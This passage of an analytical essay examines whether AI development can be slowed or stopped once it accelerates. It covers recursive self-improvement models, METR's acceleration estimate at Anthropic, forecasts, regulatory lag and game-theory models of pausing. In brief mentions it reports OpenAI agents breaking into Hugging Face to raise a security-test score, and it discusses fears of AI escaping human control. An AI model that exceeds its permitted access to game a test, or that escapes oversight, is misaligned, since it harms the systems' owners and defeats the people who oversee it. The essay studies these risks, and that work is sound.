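# The bobsled view of AI: can development be slowed or reversed once it accelerates?

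## What does the bobsled view claim?

The bobsled view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that once AI progress has gathered speed, people have no practical way to slow it or leave it and can at most steer. The name comes from the winter sport, in which a crew pushes a sled for up to 50 metres, typically in under six seconds, and has it moving at more than 40 km/h before climbing in, according to the International Olympic Committee's page on the *International Bobsleigh and Skeleton Federation*. The sled then accelerates downhill and can pass 150 km/h. The pilot steers with small movements, because a large one at that speed would cause a crash. The brakeman pulls the brake only after the finish line.

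In AI, the push stands for the money and labour that companies spend to get development moving. The slope is whatever keeps it accelerating afterwards: competition, profit, and AI systems that help build better AI systems. Steering stands for safety tests, regulation and choices about which uses come first. The brake is the power to halt development. People who hold the view can accept that this power exists, since a government can order a data centre to shut down, but they doubt that anyone will use it once development is accelerating. The image biases the argument in their favour because a moving sled needs nothing more from its crew to keep going, whereas AI development uses up chips, electricity and investors' money every day, and the people who supply these can refuse.

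The label "bobsled view" is informal and has no known originator. The closest match in print is the "vibe bobsled", described by the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* (2026). She knows of nobody else who uses that phrase. Her metaphor describes a single programmer's growing reliance on AI. At first the programmer treats AI as a fancy autocomplete. Later, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) write the code and the programmer reviews it. Eventually the programmer stops reviewing it. Each step is voluntary, but the programmer is drawn to the next one because AI writes code far faster than a person can check it, and careful checking loses the speed that made the tool attractive.

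Lemmer-Webber cites an experiment to show how slow checking is. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner hid three bugs in a 100-line section of voting-machine software. Expert reviewers who knew which lines to search spent about 20 hours between them, and none found the hardest bug. The reviewers were few and no AI took part, so the result supports the point about checking better than it supports the idea that programmers have no choice. The bobsled view extends that idea from one programmer to companies and countries.

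### Terms

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Frontier companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can switch a model off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

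"Stopping AI" can mean slowing, pausing or reversing it. Slowing AI means lowering its rate of progress, pausing it means halting progress for a time, and reversing it means withdrawing capabilities already in use. All three came up in 2026. In June the US government briefly reversed AI by taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to score higher on a security test. OpenAI then paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026).

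These events show that one company can stop AI work for a few weeks, which rules out the crudest reading of the bobsled view. The serious reading is about a lasting halt that binds everyone able to build frontier AI.

A change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or would demand so much that no one able to undo it would do so. This can be true of AI development, if nobody can or will end the work of building stronger models, and of AI's effects, if they would outlast that work. For example, a permanent halt tomorrow would not bring back model weights that developers have already published. But even if no one could stop the industry, a law might still keep some of its products out of courtrooms or weapons. The bobsled view is a claim about development, though much of the alarm around it comes from beliefs about effects.

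### The argument in four premises

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Rivals prevent any company or country from slowing alone.
3. Money and dependence raise the cost of withdrawing AI.
4. Institutions react more slowly than the technology changes.

On the bobsled view, by the time anyone with the power to stop AI development wants to, stopping it will be impossible or will require sacrifices they are unwilling to make, and they will only be able to steer it.

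The first premise describes a loop that older technologies lacked. Steam engines, for example, did not design better steam engines, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that no earlier technology could accelerate its own development by itself. In the full loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Anthropic's in-house institute reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". As Felstead (2026) notes, the institute stressed in mid-2026 that AI had not reached that point, though it was already accelerating AI development. The premise depends only on the weaker fact that each generation of models shortens the work on the next.

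The bobsled view also doesn't require a sudden leap. The 2023 essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. The essay is about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

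Much of the testimony for the second premise comes from AI developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from their public admissions that AI is moving too quickly and that no single developer can fix this by holding back, because a company controls only its own pace. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. This testimony deserves some suspicion, because "our rivals force us to race" is also a convenient excuse for racing. But people with less need for an excuse reach a similar view. *State of play of AI progress*, a critique of forecasts of runaway AI research, names competition between companies or countries as probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. It in effect accepts the second premise while doubting the first, so one could be true even if the other is false.

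The third premise concerns money and dependence. Financial pressure acts at once. According to *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a firm that finds a cheaper way to do valuable work forces its competitors to adapt or go out of business. Dependence builds slowly. In an example from Lemmer-Webber's essay, some software teams now let AI keep adding code until no person understands the whole, and then rely on AI to explain the parts. Such a team cannot give up AI and carry on as before, because nobody is left who can maintain the software. Such a process ends in lock-in, where switching away costs more than anyone will pay, even if a better alternative exists.

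The fourth premise is about reaction lag, the time between a warning sign and an effective response. In June 2026, Amodei wrote of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and judged that policymakers' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI. A year's lag matters much more if the first premise holds than it would for a technology that changes over decades, because a rule written for one generation of models may take effect two generations later. A response that works can also become outdated. *Who Can Say No?* cites a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that being able to prevent a critical incident today does not guarantee control over more capable systems.

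### Three strengths of the claim

People state the conclusion at three strengths. To define them exactly, let C(t) be the burden of stopping AI development in year t, counting lost income, lost military advantage and the effort of enforcement. Let W(t) be the greatest burden that the governments or companies able to stop it would accept in that year.

In the rising-cost version, C(t) grows every year. In the deadline version, C(t) rises above W(t) at some date T and stays above it, so stopping is possible before T but not after. In the impossible version, C(t) is already above W(t) and will stay there.

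The rising-cost version needs only the third premise. Even a single company with no rivals would become harder to shut down as more hospitals, banks and software teams came to rely on it. This version is the easiest to defend, but it implies less than people tend to assume, because W(t) can rise too. A frightening accident raises what people will pay for safety. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of fast development, told interviewers after the Hugging Face break-in that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development. If willingness to pay rises faster than cost, stopping becomes more likely even as it gets more expensive each year.

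The deadline version needs stronger assumptions, and there are two ways to reach it. The third premise is enough by itself if its effect is strong enough to cause lock-in. The first and fourth premises are enough together if AI research moves so fast that models go from worrying to uncontrollable before people can react. The second premise explains why nobody acts early, but a deadline could exist without it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives an economic reason to care about the date. In its model, a decision-maker learns how dangerous a technology is partly by using more of it and partly by waiting. Restraint today has an option value because the decision-maker can still halt if bad news arrives in the meantime. After T, that option is worth nothing. The paper quotes Samuel Butler, who asked in 1872 whether people should not check the advance of machines "while we can still check it".

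The four premises as stated are too weak to support the claim that slowing AI development is impossible. The second is that nobody can slow down *alone*, but rivals might still slow down together. The fourth is that institutions are slow, but they might still act eventually. The claim needs stronger premises, namely that rivals can never make and enforce a joint agreement and that governments can never impose one. Its defenders argue that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, little more than data and compute in the right combination. They conclude that any state with both could carry on after the others stopped, and that there is no way to make it comply.

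That is a strong claim about politics, and some of the obstacles look removable. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in which companies could verify one another's compliance. Felstead objected that antitrust law might prevent this, but legislators can amend that law. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that policymakers develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads inside data centres and fund methods for verifying international agreements. Neither proposal is guaranteed to succeed, but a slowdown is impossible only if every such proposal fails. Getting governments to agree is harder. When the company heads endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments did not join them.

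### Opposite aims, shared premises

Some campaigners for an immediate halt compare AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff hidden in fog. Nobody knows where the cliff is, and the train takes a long time to stop, because Washington would have to decide, then reach an agreement with China, then bring in the rest of the world. The campaigners argue that stopping also gets harder every year as AI companies get richer, more chips and data centres come into service, and more of society runs on AI. The argument combines this growing difficulty with reaction lag, and it does not depend on any estimate of T, because not knowing the date is itself the reason to hurry. But it asks for a great deal, since the same campaigners concede that a pause by the United States alone would last only a few months or years, until others caught up.

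Others tie the deadline to a particular kind of system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human professionals across many fields, and superintelligence would substantially surpass humans in all of them. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They also think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build something else instead.

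In February 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a very different version, *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* (Upadhyaya, 2026). The paper argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, and that trying would be undesirable anyway while adversaries continue. This is the version in which stopping is impossible, and it relies on the second and third premises and hardly at all on the first. However, Upadhyaya says governments must steer AI "while leverage still exists". The paper proposes that the United States and India agree on capability thresholds that trigger safety testing, and treat chips and data centres as strategic infrastructure. It would also protect open-weight models, subject to those thresholds. That protection is hard to reconcile with the rest, because publishing a model's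 weights gives away the leverage that Upadhyaya wants governments to use.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) likewise doubts that anyone can slow the AI race and looks for a form of oversight that does not need the industry's permission. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, believe that fast, unconstrained technological development is the way to solve global problems. They therefore see little reason to slow AI, even if it can be slowed.

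Amodei has moved between these positions. In April 2025 he called the technology's progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026, he was calling the same exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since slowing is different from stopping, but the later one makes sense only if someone is able to slow development. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government that July to help build the tools for slowing AI, should it ever become necessary. Their request implies that these tools are unfinished but can be finished in time.

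The main opposing view, AI as Normal Technology, holds that AI will spread through workplaces and institutions over decades, as electricity did, no matter how fast laboratories improve it. If so, people will have time to notice harm and respond to it, and the speed of AI research is weak evidence of whether society can still change course.

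## Could AI research speed up faster than people can react?

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is older than the AI industry. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

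Good's loop begins only when a machine surpasses every person, but in today's AI companies it begins much earlier, because AI can take over research one task at a time. To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code, test it on a small model, read the results, and put the changes that work into a full training run. An AI system that only writes the code already shortens this cycle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models now produce most of the code at the leading AI developers, while four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line. With a shorter cycle, the next model arrives sooner, and it may be good enough to read the results as well. A later one may choose the experiments. Recursive self-improvement is complete when none of the steps needs a person.

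### A model of the feedback loop

Each improvement in AI could take longer than the last, although Good assumed otherwise. Better machines do more research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger, and the standard model of this feedback loop represents the balance with a single number.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a fixed stock of chips can do with it. If S doubles, the same chips do what would have taken twice as many chips before. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

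S = E^r

so r is the number of times the software doubles when total research doubles. If r = 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good. If r = 0.5, total research has to quadruple before the software doubles.

While people do the research, its pace depends on hiring. Once AI does it, the pace is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month on the same chips. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but that research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the results for three values of r, starting from S = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

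| r | Growth in total research needed to double S | First five doublings, in months | S after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 64 |

With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the fifth takes eight years. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and the first five take about 17 months in total.

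Suppose legislators start work on a law on the day the loop closes, with level 1 software in mind, and take 18 months to pass it. By then, the software is at level 4, 8 or 64, depending on r.

In practice they would start later, after an accident or once the trend was clear. All three cases reach the same level at month six. The second doubling comes at month 10 if r = 2 and at month 12 if r = 1, a gap that noisy test scores could easily hide. A law begun at month six would pass at month 24. With r = 2, the equation gives no value for that date, because each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 20.5 months. No real process can do this. At some point software gets nearly all the performance a chip can give, and r falls. We don't know how many doublings come before that point.

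Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of that range, each doubling of the software takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top, 0.6 times as long. At 1.2, the speed-up is modest. Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the software doubles between three and four times in 18 months, compared with exactly three times at a steady pace.

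For anyone writing a law, the length of the first doubling can matter as much as r. If the software doubles every three months and the pace never accelerates, it still reaches level 64 in 18 months, as it does in the explosive case. AI research could therefore move faster than a legislature can respond, even without an intelligence explosion.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from a single company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method most fully. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute,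 headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score so that people can compare models evaluated on different tests. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

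METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" there.

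Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore the judgment of people who saw the data but could not publish their reasons.

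The public part of the evidence gives different results depending on how people analyse it. Across METR's alternative methods, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, redraws METR's graph with several other trend lines. With one choice of models, the points fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the publicly released models alone could support a case for the jump without acceleration, but the unreleased models that METR included rule that out.

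Together, the data make some acceleration very likely, but its size is uncertain. The test scores are for tasks with clear right answers, and nobody knows how closely they track the harder parts of research. The tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress as models approach full marks.

We couldn't infer r even from a precisely measured twofold speed-up. While AI is taking over research tasks, it adds to the human workforce, and that alone accelerates progress, even if r is 0.5. The difference would show up only after AI does all the research. Progress would then start to slow down if r is below 1 and keep speeding up if r is above 1.

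### Do scarce chips and slow experiments break the loop?

The loop depends on research, which requires both generating and testing ideas. Testing them means training models, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. If AI produces ideas ten times as fast but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will wait in a queue.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this constraint to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation goes backwards from the result:

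1. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so software efficiency has to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. She puts the factor at two to three.
2. Improving the software takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips stays on trend, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software progress, or about four to nine times.
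3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Her final figure is about ten times.

A tenfold boost means that researchers do ten days' work in every calendar day. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, close to her result, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey and criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

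Her calculation also shows how strongly the shortage of chips dampens the loop. A tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress. The loop can still accelerate, but only if AI labour grows extremely fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks less of the acceleration is due to AI. He assumes software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. A company with a fixed supply of chips would then need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its software progress. If it also doubled its research chips, it would need only twice the labour. A company whose researchers have more ideas worth testing has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Once Tadepalli accounts for the additional chips, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

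METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in Anthropic's research compute, which also includes the chips used for experiments. Some economists hold that if only one input to research grows faster, the slower input sets the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this view refuted because progress has doubled even though only labour, not compute, has grown much faster. But if Anthropic's research compute also grew faster, the doubling is little evidence of what happens when compute stays fixed.

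Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models recently brought a large increase in useful labour. He also thinks the third is slightly stronger. He is less worried about the second than before, though he still finds it plausible that compute will hold research back later. Some improvements may also work only on larger models, and researchers would not discover those without more chips. METR did not foresee any such bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

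He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable" and "still could go either way". He adds that automation would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and that society could not handle even that pace.

### How soon do forecasters expect full automation?

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at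 virtually all tasks before 2028.

They start from METR's figures, which they take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They then estimate the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments) gives July or September 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. In their own simulation of AI progress, the runs that match the 1.7 figure give a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

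The results are close together, but this is less reassuring than agreement between separate sources would be, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. METR's report influenced them most. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the 1.7 figure is too high and the dates based on it are too early. The forecasters published in a hurry because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

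Their forecasts show how much a year's evidence can move such dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leading authors, had just moved his median date for an AI that replaces a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August 2026, he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Revising a forecast in response to new data is good practice, but a forecast that has changed this much in three months could change again, in either direction.

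Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040. He debated Kokotajlo on a podcast later in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

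They disagree mostly about the second link in Davidson's chain. Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself many times over with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. He accepts that this could happen, but thinks there is too little evidence to consider it likely. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

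Erdil's forecast is still fast by ordinary standards. For 2027, he predicts robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop. Both men agreed that a plan is needed whether the chance is 20% or 50%. A 20% chance within about two years is far higher than the risk most governments accept from a power station or an aircraft.

### A new frontier model every day?

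Some forecasts need much more caution. In the summer of 2026, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote that a simple linear regression on how often companies release frontier models "predicts a new frontier model will be produced roughly every day by January 2027". Mowshowitz quotes the forecast in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, along with Hammond's own doubt that daily releases would make sense. Hammond expected companies to keep most new models private by then.

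A regression fits a curve to past data and extends it. The analyst chooses the shape of the curve, and when intervals are shrinking, that choice determines the forecast. Suppose three gaps between releases last 120, 85 and 60 days. A straight line through them puts the next gap at 28 days and the one after that below zero, which would mean releasing a model before its predecessor. If each gap is instead a constant fraction of the last, the next two are 42 and 30 days. Both curves fit the three known gaps well, but their forecasts differ.

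Release dates are also a poor measure of progress. A company can release a small improvement under a new name or hold back a large one for months. On METR's graph, Anthropic's index score has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, or 0.08 points a day. At that rate, models released a day apart would be practically identical. Their scores would differ by far less than the 1.6 to 1.7 points dprkay found between what appear to be two versions of the same underlying model.

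Hammond also made a much stronger prediction: once AI does all AI research, capability will advance at least as much every 24 hours as it used to in three to six months. Progress would have to be 90 to 180 times faster than before, whereas METR measured a factor of about two. The feedback model allows this in principle. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the time per doubling falls to one day after fifteen doublings, a little over 20 months from the start. By then the software would be about 33,000 times as good on the same chips. The prediction therefore depends on r staying high across an enormous range, which Erdil doubts.

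The date for daily new models from Hammond's regression is about the start of January 2027. At the start of December 2026, each leading company was still releasing frontier models weeks apart. If companies start keeping new models private, as he expects, outsiders won't be able to tell whether he was right.

Even an accurate measurement can suggest an acceleration that isn't happening. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A change in each company's share of the total can produce this pattern without a feedback loop. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, without either company having to speed up.

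METR's estimate is better than these because it measures what models can do, includes unreleased models and has an error range. But it covers only one year, and the forecasts for 2027 extend it to conditions nobody has observed.

### Reaction lag

Amodei compares AI and government to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature, to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Treebeard takes a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre in the several years that Congress can take to act. Since Congress can take that long, 18 months for a new law is optimistic.

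He sees some value in the slowness, because governments have grave powers and it is usually better that they don't use them in haste. Acting early is also risky. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not say exactly how the danger would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real problem. The company therefore supported laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

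This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites: a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Faster research makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself. How much worse depends on whether Amodei's forecast is right. He thinks the country of geniuses is likely within a year or two if current trends continue. If Erdil is right and full automation takes until 2040, Congress could spend several years on a law and still have time to revise it.

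Noticing the problem also takes time, even for people with unusual access. Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. At twice the old rate of progress, Anthropic would have made improvements in that time that previously took more than seven months.

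Governments can react faster by deciding in advance what they'll do. Amodei proposes that independent testers examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers, one of which is automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. With such a law in force, officials could act on a test result without waiting for a new vote in Congress.

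However, blocking a model's release would not stop a company from using it for its own research. This use can begin long before the model is sold, and it drives the feedback loop. The law would have to cover models inside the company as well, and testers would have to examine them frequently, since an annual inspection would be of little use if the software doubled every three months.

How long people have to react also depends on more than research speed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because society has to adapt to new capabilities before they can have their full effect. His argument offers little reassurance about systems that could do damage from inside the laboratory.

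The bobsled view also assumes that having less time to react will leave people unable to stop, but the feedback model does not support that step. In the model, research effort is proportional to S only while the chips are running. If someone switches them off, effort falls to zero and S stops rising, whether r is 0.5 or 2. After 18 months with r = 2, the software is 64 times as good, but it still runs on the same chips in the same buildings. Tadepalli's argument also suggests that people could intervene. If the acceleration depends on a growing supply of chips for experiments, regulators can slow it by limiting that supply, and he says his result supports this kind of rule.

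Many of the people with the shortest forecasts also think AI development could be slowed or stopped. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz, who thinks rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, writes that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them.

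People would lose the ability to stop AI development only if something happened besides acceleration, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. The researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Kokotajlo fears that the AI systems themselves will escape human control. Speed makes both dangers worse by leaving less time to secure the weights or test the models. But how likely either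 one is depends on security, on how the systems behave and on what rivals do, and the value of r can't settle any of these.

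## Does competition prevent any one company or country from slowing down?

The second premise of the bobsled view is that a company or country that slows down alone loses its place without making anyone safer. Anthropic has said this about itself. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as writing that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Whether the premise is true depends on what a company gains by racing and how much danger it adds. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps separate these two factors.

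People who discuss AI competition mostly have in mind either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, whatever the other does, so the promise doesn't help unless someone enforces it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects help does best to go after the stag, and one who doubts it does best to settle for a hare. Neither gains by breaking a promise to hunt the stag if the other keeps it, so the promise can work without enforcement if they have good reason to trust each other.

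### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both paused than if they both raced.

Now add the risk of a catastrophe. Let L be the loss each company would suffer in one, p the chance of one if a single company races, and q the chance if both do. A company that pauses bears the risk too. Its payoffs are:

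| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 − pL |
| **Race** | 4 − pL | 1 − qL |

If its rival pauses, a company does better to pause when 3 is more than 4 − pL, that is, when pL exceeds 1. If its rival races, the company does better to pause when (q − p)L exceeds 1. The second condition uses q − p because a company that pauses alone removes only the danger it would have added, and the danger from its rival remains.

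With L = 30, small changes in p and q produce four different games:

| p | q | Best reply to a pausing rival | Best reply to a racing rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is always best |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | Race | Pause | Chicken: each wants the other to pause |

At p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, a company does better by pausing whatever its rival does. It gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the rival races. If q falls to 0.06, racing against a racing rival gives −0.8, which is better than −1.5. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival, and a company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to pause.

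A company that thinks a race with its rival has a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe can still be right not to pause alone, because the rival would create most of that danger anyway.

The game assumes that both companies agree about the risk. If one believes that p is 0.05 and q is 0.10, and the other thinks both numbers are ten times too high, the first will pause and the second will race, so the less worried company sets the pace. L also includes only the company's own losses. Felstead points out that the people who would bear most of the risk are not party to any transaction with the developers, so a government that counted their losses would have a larger L and more reason to pause.

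Adding more companies makes pausing alone harder to justify. If ten are already racing, an eleventh may add very little danger, and a company hoping for a joint pause has to trust all the others. That trust is harder because a company can announce a pause and keep training in secret. But companies in the game choose only once, while a real company that pauses can start again if it catches a rival cheating. This makes trying a pause less risky than it is in the game.

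### Would one company's stop make it easier for others?

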